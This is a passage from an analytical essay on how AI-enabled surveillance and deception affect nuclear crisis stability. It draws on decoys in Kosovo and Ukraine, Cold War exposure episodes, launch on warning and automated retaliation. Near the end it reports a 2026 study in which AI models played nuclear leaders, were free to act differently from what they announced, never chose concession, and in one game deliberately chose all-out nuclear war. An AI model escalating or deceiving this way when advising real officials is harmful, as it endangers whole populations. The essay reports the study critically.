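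According to The Independent, NATO accepted 93 of the 181 claimed hits on these vehicles, 26 based on wrecks and 67 on other evidence. It found that 19 claims were duplicates and nine were hits on decoys, and it could not confirm the other 60. Decoys account for 5% of the claims, or 38% if every unconfirmed hit was also on a decoy. The true figure is hard to know because the best decoys would have been the least likely to be counted as decoys.

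A leaked American report recorded only 58 accurate strikes, against the 744 that NATO had confirmed (Dejevsky, *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, 2000). Rebecca Grant replied in *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) that the report was a draft covering one part of the study, and that the Yugoslav army had used about 100 heavy transporters to remove tanks before investigators arrived. Grant had been an Air Force consultant on the campaign, but her objection is reasonable, since armies do recover damaged equipment.

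Even NATO's figures suggest that hiding protected more tanks than decoys did. By day 38 of the bombing, NATO had validated strikes on only 11 of an estimated 350 tanks in Kosovo. The Yugoslav army had dug in, parked tanks between buildings and stopped driving in the open. Decoys became more common during the war, according to a NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019), but in the final study only 25 of 1,102 validated strikes on vehicles and guns of all kinds were on decoys.

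### Ukraine

Decoys in Ukraine have to deceive drones that may watch a position for days. The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest makes a copy of the American M777 howitzer for less than $1,000, while the real gun costs up to $2 million. The company told CNN that Russia had destroyed hundreds of its decoys, Euromaidan Press reported. That is the manufacturer's own figure, but at these prices the decoys would be worth making even if Russia ignored most of them. Some decoys contain heaters so that they resemble real equipment to heat sensors as well as cameras, according to United24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*.

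The decoy makers improve their designs by watching which ones the Russians attack. One maker said in The Irish Times' *Ukraine decoy weapons exert fake military might and trigger Russian arms wastage* (2023) that they change a decoy if it stands untouched for too long. The Russian army in effect does the job of the second program in Geist and Blumenthal's pair, by showing the makers which fakes are convincing. A state that fears a disarming strike gets no such feedback, because it would learn how good its decoys were only during the strike.

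Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes how Ukraine's Patriot air-defence units also imitate daily life around their decoys. Teams stay near fake radars and launchers and move them about. After an attack they tend to the wreckage, which persuades the Russians that they hit something valuable. In a nuclear war, similar tactics could make an attacker think it had destroyed a launcher that was still hidden nearby.

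Russia has tried to confuse image recognition. In 2026 its forces painted vehicles with vivid stripes as Ukraine stepped up attacks with AI-assisted drones. The engineer Todd Humphreys explains in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the classifier's training images. Russia had earlier covered bombers with tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that the chief technology officer of US Central Command confirmed this was to confuse missiles that compare a target's image with a stored one.

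These are battlefield reports rather than controlled tests, so they show that the method can work but not how many vehicles it saves. Humphreys expects any one pattern to stop working soon, because engineers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. A nuclear force could avoid this by keeping its wartime paint hidden in garages until a crisis. Its rival would then have no images to train on, although the force could not be sure the paint would work.

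### When the leading state is also better at deception

Geist argues that the hider has an advantage because it knows its own forces. A lagging state has that knowledge but may lack the software to make full use of it. It can test a decoy against its own drones and classifiers, but not against its rival's. If the rival's system is several years ahead, a decoy that passes every test at home might fail immediately. Simple physical measures are least affected by this problem, since better software does not help a camera see into a tunnel.

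The leading state can also use AI to disguise its own forces, which its rival already has trouble seeing. It might make an airbase look quiet while crews load the bombers. Hiding such preparations could matter more than finding a few extra launchers, since the survival of China's launchers in the CSIS modelling depended on an early alert.

Deception can also help an attacker. Russia sends cheap decoy drones into Ukraine among the armed ones, and ABC News' *Operation False Target* describes a type with a camera that locates air defences in its last moments. The United States reportedly recorded the voices of Soviet ground controllers in the 1980s, and Long and Green note that it could have used the recordings to send pilots misleading instructions. Software that can imitate any voice would make this much easier. Better AI for deception may therefore help the lagging state protect its launchers,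 but it could help the leading state even more by letting it attack by surprise.

A deception can save the lagging state's weapons without deterring an attack. Suppose the leading state believes that its classifier still catches 90% of the lagging state's 20 launchers, but new camouflage has cut this to 60%. It attacks expecting two launchers to survive and finds that eight have. Had it known about the camouflage, it might not have attacked. The lagging state therefore needs its rival to suspect a deception without learning how it works. Perhaps it could reveal a few decoys and keep the best ones secret. But Geist and Blumenthal quote Bracken's warning that it is hard to prove a deception will work.

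### The cost to reassurance

The doubt that protects launchers also makes it harder for a state to show that it is peaceful. Suppose the leading state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is preparing to attack, and then photographs the rival's trucks parked in their garages. If such a photograph is 95% likely when the rival is peaceful and only 10% likely when it is preparing to attack, the estimate falls from 20% to about 3%. But suppose the rival has decoys good enough to fill the garages after the real trucks have left. The photograph might then be 80% likely even when the rival is preparing to attack, and the estimate would fall only to 17%.

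Even if the lagging state bought the decoys only to protect itself, it can no longer reassure its rival by keeping its trucks at home. Geist and Blumenthal expect even sincere efforts at mutual transparency to suffer, because each side would suspect the other of deception. They predict more vigilance and spending, and more fatigue among forces that have to stay ready. On-site inspections could settle some of these doubts but would also reveal which trucks were decoys.

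## How a lagging state learns that it is exposed

A state buys decoys only if it suspects that its launchers need protecting. In the island crisis, the leading state acts on what it has found, but the lagging state acts on what it believes the leading state has found. Each state can be right or wrong about the danger, so there are four cases.

The lagging state's leaders had reason to strike first if they believed their launchers were hidden but put the chance of an attack above 92%. That threshold fell to 60% if they thought the rival had located the launchers. For the leading state, counting harm in cities lost, the threshold was 10% if it had found 54 launchers and 83% if it had found only ten, because it would then lose 50 cities by striking first instead of six.

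| Case | Launchers the leading state has found | Lagging state strikes above | Leading state strikes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed and aware | 54 | 60% | 10% |
| Exposed and unaware | 54 | 92% | 10% |
| Safe but afraid | 10 | 60% | 83% |
| Safe and confident | 10 | 92% | 83% |

The lagging state's threshold for striking depends only on what it believes. Leaders who put the chance of an attack at 70% would strike in both cases where they feel exposed, although in one the rival has found only ten launchers.

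When the lagging state knows it is exposed, both sides have a reason to hurry. The lagging state will try to move its launchers to new hiding places, and the leading state will see that its information about their locations is about to go out of date. When the lagging state is exposed but doesn't know it, it leaves its launchers where they are and may bargain boldly because it thinks its rival would not dare to attack. The leading state then has its best opportunity to strike but little fear of being attacked, so it can wait. This can change quickly if the lagging state discovers during the crisis that it is exposed.

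A state that is safe but afraid behaves as if it were exposed. It disperses its mobile missiles or prepares to fire them, and its rival sees an alert that it cannot explain. The rival will find it difficult to reassure the state, because no government can prove that it does not know where another's missiles are. The United States was arguably safe but afraid in the 1970s. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes how Soviet missile modernisation made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable, which led to a massive American build-up. When a state is safe and confident, neither side has much reason to strike, and a crisis is about as stable as it can be between two nuclear powers.

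### When a state reveals what it can see

The leading state can partly control whether its rival knows it is exposed, because it can announce what it has found. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that guarantees retaliation but has not yet told anyone, so the machine deters nobody. Announcing that machine would not have made it less effective, but a rival that learns of a method for finding its submarines may be able to defeat it. The rival may not believe the leading state has such a method without proof, and the proof may show the rival what to fix.

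Green and Long suggest that a state deciding whether to reveal a secret capability should consider whether it has other ways to do the same job and how easily its rival could respond. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal*, concludes that states are more likely to signal such a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival can counter it.

Suppose a tracking method is worth 100 to the leading state in a war, and revealing it would bring a political gain of 30. If the rival would then have a 90% chance of defeating the method, and a replacement would restore only 20 of its value, the expected loss from revealing it is 72. This exceeds the gain, so the state keeps the method secret. If the chance is 20% and a replacement would restore 70, the expected loss is only 6, and revealing the method is worthwhile.

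East German intelligence sources described an American programme of the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, for disrupting Soviet military communications, including the control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily if they had known about it, so the United States had good reason to keep it secret. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. This disclosure was less risky because the United States had other ways to listen and the Soviet air-defence forces were slow to change their procedures.

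The weaknesses a lagging state could fix most easily are the ones its rival has most reason to keep secret. If the lagging state's crews could escape detection by changing how they use their radios, the leading state would be unlikely to reveal that their radio use gives them away.

A state can take a middle course by revealing that a capability works while misleading its rival about how. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, feeding false technical information to Soviet spies. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also favours showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. He adds that weapons kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody has practised with them.

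Secrecy can also leave officials poorly informed about their own government's forces. Green and Long describe American war games in which most players had no access to the most secret programmes and had to trust that they would work. A diplomat in the leading state might sincerely tell the lagging state that its launchers are safe, without knowing that another department has found them.

### Soviet submarines and the Walker spy ring

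American tracking of Soviet missile submarines shows how long a state can remain exposed, and how it may find out. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* explains that the US Navy laid a network of underwater microphones, called SOSUS, to exploit the way sound travels through deep water. Sound slows down as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. It therefore bends back towards the depth where it travels slowest, and can cross hundreds of miles with little loss of clarity. SOSUS gave a submarine's rough position, which American submarines and patrol aircraft used to find and track it.

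American submarines followed Soviet submarines so closely that they collided at least three times in 1970 alone. The Soviet navy could infer from a collision that an American submarine had been nearby, but not how many other Soviet submarines the Americans were following.

The Soviet Union learned much more from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began spying for it in the late 1960s and later recruited others. Walker's material covered American submarine operations, war plans and SOSUS. The Soviets took countermeasures, as American officials had feared. Green and Long write that the United States needed years to recover part of its ability to track Soviet submarines.

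Even so, knowing about the problem did not quickly solve it. In 1978, about a decade after Walker began spying, the American submarine *Batfish* followed a Soviet missile submarine continuously for 44 days. Stolen documents could not quiet the submarines the Soviet Union already had, but it could build new ones and keep them in safer waters. Keeping them there became easier in the 1970s, when the Delta class received missiles that could reach the United States from near the Soviet coast. Better missiles would have made this attractive even without Walker, and Holmes also mentions a longstanding Soviet preference for defence, so it is hard to say how much of the change the spy ring caused. But the Soviet Union had years of peace in which to adapt, and a state that learned of its exposure during a crisis would not have that time.

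American officials also discussed attacks on Soviet missile submarines in public. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, studied 15 years of public statements and found that they often described the Soviet Union as expecting such attacks. In 1985 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that American submarines would attack these submarines "in the first five minutes of the war". By then the Soviets had learned so much about American methods that official silence probably protected those methods less than it had in the 1960s.

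### The missile gap and the 1961 disclosure

Soviet leaders knew in 1961 that they had very few missiles able to reach the United States, but they did not know how clearly the Americans could see this. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on it in 1960.

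Photographs from the Corona satellites, which began returning film in the summer of 1960, ended that belief. In June 1961, American intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September the estimate was 10 to 25, and the true number was about four. Soviet bombers were vulnerable too. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* quotes the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall, who wrote in 1960 that the bombers took six to eight hours to load and called them "sitting ducks".

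This discovery came during a crisis over Berlin. Khrushchev was threatening to end Western rights of access to West Berlin, and East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall in August. The existing American plan for nuclear war was a single enormous attack that planners expected to kill more than 100 million people in the Soviet Union and China. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, described a smaller alternative in a memorandum of September 5. About 55 bombers would fly in low and attack 88 aiming points: 46 bomber bases, 26 bases where bombers could stop on the way to their targets, and two points at each of eight missile sites. Kaysen expected fewer than a million Soviet deaths.

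Kaysen thought a first strike had a fair chance of success, but he could not promise that it would destroy every Soviet weapon. A few million to more than ten million Americans might have died. The idea appalled Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter and adviser. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, worried about the weapons that might survive. Kennedy asked his generals about a first strike but did not order one.

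On October 21, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told a group of business leaders in Virginia that the United States could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Washington had to accept Soviet boasts. He revealed what the United States knew but kept the source secret by not mentioning the satellites. The Soviets could have done little to hide their missile sites anyway, because their first intercontinental missile needed a huge launch complex served by a railway.

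The speech did not change how vulnerable Soviet forces were, but the Soviet Union now clearly knew that it was exposed. The following May, Khrushchev decided to send shorter-range missiles to Cuba. The Soviets planned to install 40 launchers, which would have roughly doubled the number of their land-based missiles able to hit the United States.

Gilpatric's speech probably contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev could rely on boasts while Americans believed in the missile gap, but after the speech he needed real missiles sooner than his factories could supply them. In his memoirs he wrote that the missiles in Cuba would have evened the balance of power, but he gave more weight to protecting Cuba, which the United States had tried to invade using Cuban exiles in April 1961. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey. Even if Gilpatric had said nothing,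 the Soviet Union would have been far behind and wanted to catch up.

The speech cannot explain Khrushchev's retreat over Berlin, since he had dropped his deadline for a settlement four days earlier. The disclosure probably made an existing problem more urgent. Khrushchev did not respond by firing the few missiles he had, but his attempt to escape his weak position led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

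### The war scare of 1983

By 1983, the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and could launch missiles within minutes, so it was much closer to being safe but afraid. Its leaders feared that the Pershing II missiles the United States was about to deploy in West Germany could destroy their command system with little warning. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had started Operation RYAN, which required officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear missile attack.

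In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode reproduces an account by Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe. Intercepted messages showed that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on alert, with one squadron in each regiment armed and ready to fly within 30 minutes. If the order applied everywhere, at least 108 aircraft were involved. One squadron asked to leave off its electronic jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem. This suggested to Perroots's analysts that the squadron was carrying weapons it had never loaded before.

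Perroots advised against raising the American alert level in response. A December report revealed that a Soviet air army had also gone on alert, including "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known this at the time. The Soviet Union may have been safer because the Americans saw only part of its alert.

Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. In 1990, after more than 75 interviews, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Soviet fear of war might have been real and criticised the earlier analysts for explaining away inconvenient facts. In its review (National Security Archive, 2015), the board wrote that Washington might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Kaplan (2021),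 in *Apocalypse Averted*, reads newly released documents as evidence that the two countries came closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

The historian Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, finding that RYAN was still a fledgling research project in 1983 and could not have played the part others have given it. The story that Able Archer nearly caused a war rests mainly on four versions of the recollections of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. None of the documents he smuggled out links RYAN directly to Able Archer, and senior Soviet officials do not mention the exercise in their memoirs. Historians who have used the archives of the Soviet Union's allies tend to be the most sceptical of the story. Miles also quotes Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, as saying in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not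 willing to start a war".

The unusual Soviet alert is well documented, but its motive is not. The analysts of 1984 argued that Moscow would have alerted more than selected air units if it had expected an attack. The 1990 review replied that they never specified what other precautions they expected to see. Soviet commanders could also have taken precautions against an attack they thought very unlikely. Miles has the stronger case that war was not close, because there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first. However, the KGB's archives remain largely closed, and the *Editorial Note* leaves open whether any Soviet leaders believed the exercise might hide an attack.

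There is better evidence of a more general fear. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist at the White House, judged that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate war but were very nervous about the military balance five to ten years ahead. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that nearly all the officials interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. The clearer view of American forces that satellite photographs provided had added to this fear, because the silos looked poorly protected and stood close together, and Soviet commanders concluded that the missiles inside were meant for attacking first.

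Searching for signs of danger can also reinforce the fears that prompted the search. Gordievsky told his debriefers that reports from the KGB's London office had done this in Moscow. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Able Archer at 35* (2018) draws a lesson about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. A lagging state that orders its spies to look for evidence of a secret AI system will probably receive reports that seem to confirm it, even if no such system exists.

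### Exposure through software

The Soviet Union learned of its exposure from a spy and a speech. But in the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy points out that rivals may not see a leap in a state's ability to process intelligence it already collects, so they may not know that they need to respond. A new program could then search ten years of stored photographs and radio intercepts for habits that human analysts had missed, so the lagging state's past carelessness could expose it.

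Finding no sign of a rival's new capability is less reassuring when the capability is easy to hide. Suppose a lagging state's intelligence service thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival can track its launchers. If tracking required a new satellite fleet, which the service would have a 90% chance of noticing, finding nothing would lower its estimate to about 4%. If tracking required only new software, which the service would have a 10% chance of noticing, finding nothing would lower the estimate only to about 28%. An optimistic government could ignore this remaining risk and miss a real vulnerability, while a frightened one could treat it as proof of a vulnerability that does not exist.

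The lagging state could test whether its trucks can be found by running its own AI on photographs of them. If the AI finds them, the rival can probably find them too. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the trucks are hidden, because the rival may have better software or more secret data. Pruet and colleagues note that a model's abilities also depend on how much computing power it can use on a problem. Even with an identical model, a state with fewer computers might wrongly conclude that the task was impossible.

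With so little direct evidence, the lagging state may judge the danger by what people in the leading state say about AI. Lalwani therefore advises governments to be careful when they talk about racing to build a wonder weapon. Such talk could frighten a rival whose launchers are still well hidden, as Khrushchev's boasts frightened Americans.

Horowitz presents a simplified model of how beliefs about a new technology often change. At first, people think it works better than it does. After disappointments or accidents, they trust it too little, even though it is still improving. With more experience, their expectations come to match its real performance. Horowitz does not claim that every technology follows this path.

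In the first period, both states in the island crisis could overestimate how many launchers the leading state had found. The leading state might think it had found 54 launchers when 24 of them were decoys, and so expect to lose six cities in a war in which it would actually lose 30. The lagging state might believe the same exaggerated reports and prepare to fire launchers that were still safe.

The second period could look calmer. Suppose the system publicly mistakes a convoy of milk lorries for missile launchers, and officials in both countries stop taking it seriously. As long as the leading state distrusts the system, it has little temptation to use it. But the leading state can keep testing improved versions in secret, and its rival may hear nothing about them. The leading state could therefore regain confidence in the system first, while the lagging state keeps parking its launchers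 in the same sheds.

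## What an exposed state can do in a crisis

If the lagging state learns during the island crisis that its rival can track most of its launchers, it will not have time to build silos or quieter submarines. It might try to sabotage the rival's AI, but that usually takes longer to prepare than a crisis allows. Otherwise it can only give orders to the forces it already has. Roughly from least to most dangerous, it can concede, disperse its launchers, raise their alert level, let more people order a launch, prepare to launch on warning, automate its retaliation, fire a few weapons to shock its rival, or fire everything.

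### Conceding, dispersing and going on alert

A concession makes an attack less likely, because the leading state has little reason to strike a rival that is giving way. The leading state may also have wanted its advantage in order to win concessions. Talmadge (2019), in *China and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks the United States probably pursues damage limitation to gain this kind of bargaining power, not because it plans to start a nuclear war.

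A concession is easier to make if the other side gives something too. In October 1962 Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The danger for a lagging state is that its rival will conclude that pressure works. The lagging state's launchers are still as exposed as before, so it may face a larger demand next time.

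Dispersal moves launchers out of garrisons that the rival has already mapped. In the CSIS modelling of China's forces, whether any mobile missiles survived depended largely on dispersal. But a Pentagon report that Talmadge quotes warns that dispersal would make it even harder for an enemy to tell China's nuclear missiles from its conventional ones. Better surveillance could reduce this danger, because a leading state that had tracked each launcher from its garrison might know which ones to spare. The lagging state, however, could not be sure that its rival intended to keep sparing them.

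Raising the alert level means loading bombers, joining warheads to missiles and keeping crews at their posts, so that bombers can take off and missiles can launch within minutes. Talmadge notes that it was virtually impossible for China to disarm an opponent by surprise in peacetime, because its force was small and it stored its warheads separately from its missiles. Joining them would make retaliation faster, but it would remove that reassurance just when the leading state was most nervous.

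Alerts also turn small faults into dangerous ones. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) recounts how, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to trigger the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

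### Delegation and launch on warning

A government that expects to lose its leaders or its communications can authorise officers to fire without a further order. This allows retaliation even if the leaders are killed or cut off, but it does not protect the weapons. The leading state cannot photograph such an instruction, so it may still believe that killing a few leaders would prevent retaliation. If the lagging state announces the instruction, the leading state has to worry about the judgement of every officer who received it.

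Suppose each of 60 launcher crews has a one-in-1,000 chance of firing during the crisis through error or disobedience. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one crew fires is about 6%. A false report that reached all the crews could cause many to fire at once. Some governments also have political reasons to avoid delegation. Talmadge points out that an effective Chinese submarine force would probably require the Communist Party to loosen its control over the military, because a submarine's commander needs the ability to launch.

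Launch on warning keeps the decision with the exposed state's leaders but gives them only minutes to make it. If it works, the attacker's warheads land on empty silos and garages. But the preparations may alarm the leading state, since missiles that can retaliate within five minutes can also attack first just as quickly.

The policy makes a false alarm much more dangerous. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled an American missile attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. That is hard to know, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch.

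Whether leaders should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm is 0.1% likely to be real. On a day when the chance of an attack is 1%, an alarm is 91% likely to be real. But crises also bring unusual flights, jamming and exhausted operators, which can cause more false alarms. If false alarms become ten times as common, that 91% falls to 50%.

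AI could help with this problem or make it worse. Horowitz notes that faster recognition of a launch might give leaders back some time to think. But there are no large datasets of real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train the software on simulated ones. Officers might also rely on it too much. In an experiment Horowitz cites, people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid had missed, and followed its bad advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

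### Automating retaliation

The Soviet Perimeter system shows how a state might automate part of its retaliation. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would contact the General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch. Experts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it.

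Leaders who trust a system like Perimeter have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because they expect retaliation to follow even if they die. In this respect it could be safer than launch on warning. The worst accident would require a false detection and a communications failure at the same time, but in a conventional war a single air raid could cause both, by setting off explosions near the sensors and cutting the lines to headquarters.

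Horowitz argues that states with more confidence in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces. Automation offers speed and endurance but may be unreliable. A state with submarines that nobody can find has little reason to accept that risk for the extra speed. But a state that expects to lose its forces or its leaders within minutes may decide that an unreliable system is better than none.

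American officials have shown little enthusiasm for automating nuclear decisions, and in 2016 the general in charge of the air force's bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. Russia, which is weaker than the United States in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may also find automation tempting. He adds that autocrats may want machines because they distrust their own soldiers. Russia and North Korea are both autocratic and relatively insecure, so one can't tell from their cases whether insecurity or distrust matters more.

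China is a difficult case for the argument. For decades it had one of the least secure nuclear forces, yet it did not even build the warning network that launch on warning requires. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter when it had thousands of warheads, but it worried that the order to use them might never arrive, so it too lacked full confidence in its second strike. Horowitz makes the claim with other things equal and says evidence from the coming years will test it. He also expects insecure states to be less willing to promise that humans will control every launch. If so, an agreement to make that promise might leave out the states most likely to automate.

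### When a conventional war threatens nuclear forces

The leading state could push its rival towards these choices without meaning to attack the rival's nuclear forces. The political scientist Barry Posen called this danger inadvertent escalation in a 1991 book of that name. In a conventional war, NATO might have bombed Soviet radars to protect its aircraft, but some of those radars also gave warning of nuclear attack. American submarines hunting Soviet attack submarines in northern waters might also have sunk missile submarines. Soviet leaders could have mistaken either campaign for the start of a disarming strike.

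Talmadge made a similar argument about China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). A conventional American campaign could damage China's retaliatory forces, and wartime fear could make Chinese leaders assume the worst about its purpose. They might then see limited nuclear use as the least bad option, despite their policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon report describes a more specific route, in which attacks on command centres for conventional missiles could also damage nuclear command and create "use-or-lose pressures" among China's leaders. It calls their likely response "a key unknown".

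Wu considers such escalation extremely unlikely, and Cunningham and Fravel's *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019) gives another reason to doubt it. In Chinese writings and interviews, they found little belief that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had started, which should discourage China from starting a limited one. They also found great confidence that a conventional war would not become nuclear, and worried that this confidence could make Chinese leaders slow to notice the danger.

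The evidence for Talmadge's argument that the pressure could arise is stronger than the evidence that China would give in to it. China could instead respond to a damaged radar by dispersing its launchers or asking for a ceasefire. One-sided transparency would make these responses harder, because Chinese leaders who believed that the United States could identify every nuclear launcher would struggle to accept that it had hit one by mistake.

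### Does firing first save anything?

A lagging state that fires at a rival with untouched submarines should expect destruction in return, so "use it or lose it" overstates what the state gains by firing. In the threshold model, the exposed state's loss was 60 if it struck first and 100 if it waited and was attacked. If the loss from striking first is 95 instead, striking does less expected harm than waiting only when leaders put the chance of an attack above 95%. Firing six missiles also leaves the other 54 exposed and gives the leading state a stronger reason to destroy them.

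Limited use can therefore look better than waiting only if it might change what the opponent does next. A nuclear explosion at sea, or a strike on an airfield, might frighten the leading state's president into stopping. Suppose the lagging state would lose 20 if the shock worked and 100 if it failed. By waiting, it would lose 100 if attacked and nothing otherwise. Leaders who put the chance of an attack at 60% should choose limited use only if they think the shock has more than a 50% chance of working. If they put the chance of an attack at 90%, a chance of success above 12.5% is enough.

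The exposed state could also concede. If conceding meant a loss of 30, limited use would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 87.5%. But leaders who expect a concession to end in their overthrow and execution might put the loss at 90, and then a 12.5% chance would again be enough. Limited use is most tempting when an attack seems almost certain and surrender seems nearly as bad as being attacked. The leading state can reduce the temptation by offering terms that the exposed state's government could survive.

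The shock could easily fail. The leading state might not know whether the six missiles in the air were a warning or the start of a full attack, and it would know where most of the remaining launchers were. It might destroy those launchers at once, even if the lagging state had intended to fire no more.

If the lagging state fires all its weapons, it rules out any pause and has nothing left to deter retaliation. This makes sense only to leaders who are almost certain they are about to lose everything and who still value the damage they can do.

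### How often fear of attack has started wars

States have rarely started wars mainly because they feared an imminent attack. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 interstate wars from 1816 to 1980 in the Correlates of War dataset. He classed only three as preemptive, meaning that the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Reiter thought the political costs of attacking first helped explain why there were so few.

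All three cases are open to dispute. Many historians think German leaders in 1914 wanted to fight Russia before it grew stronger, which would make their motive preventive. China joined a war already under way, and may have been more worried about a future American threat from Korea than about an immediate invasion. Historians also argue over whether Egypt was about to attack in 1967. On the other hand, a rule that counts only wars driven mainly by fear of attack leaves out those in which that fear was important but secondary.

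In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) reached a much higher figure, classing between 19% and 33% of 79 major wars from 1816 to 1997 as preemptive or preventive. The best estimate was 29%, or about 23 wars. Lindley counted wars in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it, but could not separate the two types because the data did not show how soon the attacker expected trouble. Most of the 23 could be preventive, in which case the result is compatible with Reiter's.

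Lindley also found that the states that started these wars had, on average, less than half the power of their targets, and took this as a sign of desperation. Weakness, then, does not always lead to restraint. But the method infers a state's motive from its general attitude to the existing order. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz also later found that more than 30% of the 95 wars in a newer version of the underlying dataset needed a correction to at least one basic entry, such as who started the war. Reiter counted only three preemptive wars, so a few such errors could change the rate considerably.

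A larger problem is that a sample of wars leaves out crises that ended peacefully. To estimate the danger in the island crisis, we would need to know how often states that feared a disarming strike attacked first, and how often they waited or gave way. No war in Reiter's sample began between two nuclear powers. The study is good evidence that governments usually resist the temptation to preempt, but it doesn't show how they would behave if waiting might mean losing their entire nuclear force.

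### Simulated crises between AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the model intended. When this happened, only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

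Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. It crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Twice it reached all-out nuclear war, though both times the accident rule had pushed it beyond the action it chose. The deadline games also had different stories and stakes, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

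In one scenario, designed to create fear of a first strike, each model was told that its opponent might launch within hours, that the side striking first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". In one game, Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude noted that the intelligence might be wrong, began by ordering its forces back to their pre-crisis positions, and eventually won without all-out war.

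No model in any game chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear strike or one of the most severe nuclear threats, the opponent reduced its level of escalation on the next turn in only four of 28 cases. If a real government's chance of making its opponent back down were that low, limited use would be better than waiting in the earlier example only if leaders put the chance of an attack above about 89%.

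These results are weak evidence of what a government would do. The first-strike instructions were based on the assumption that hesitation would be fatal, but leaders in a crisis would have to find out whether it was. The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and threats to destroy cities counted fully only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. The models could lose armies in the game, but they had no families or homes at risk. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently.

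The simulations are more relevant to governments that might ask AI for advice. An official could test a model in an open-ended exercise, find it cautious, and then get much more aggressive advice in a real crisis after telling it that the president had to decide by noon.

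## Network intrusions mistaken for preparation to attack

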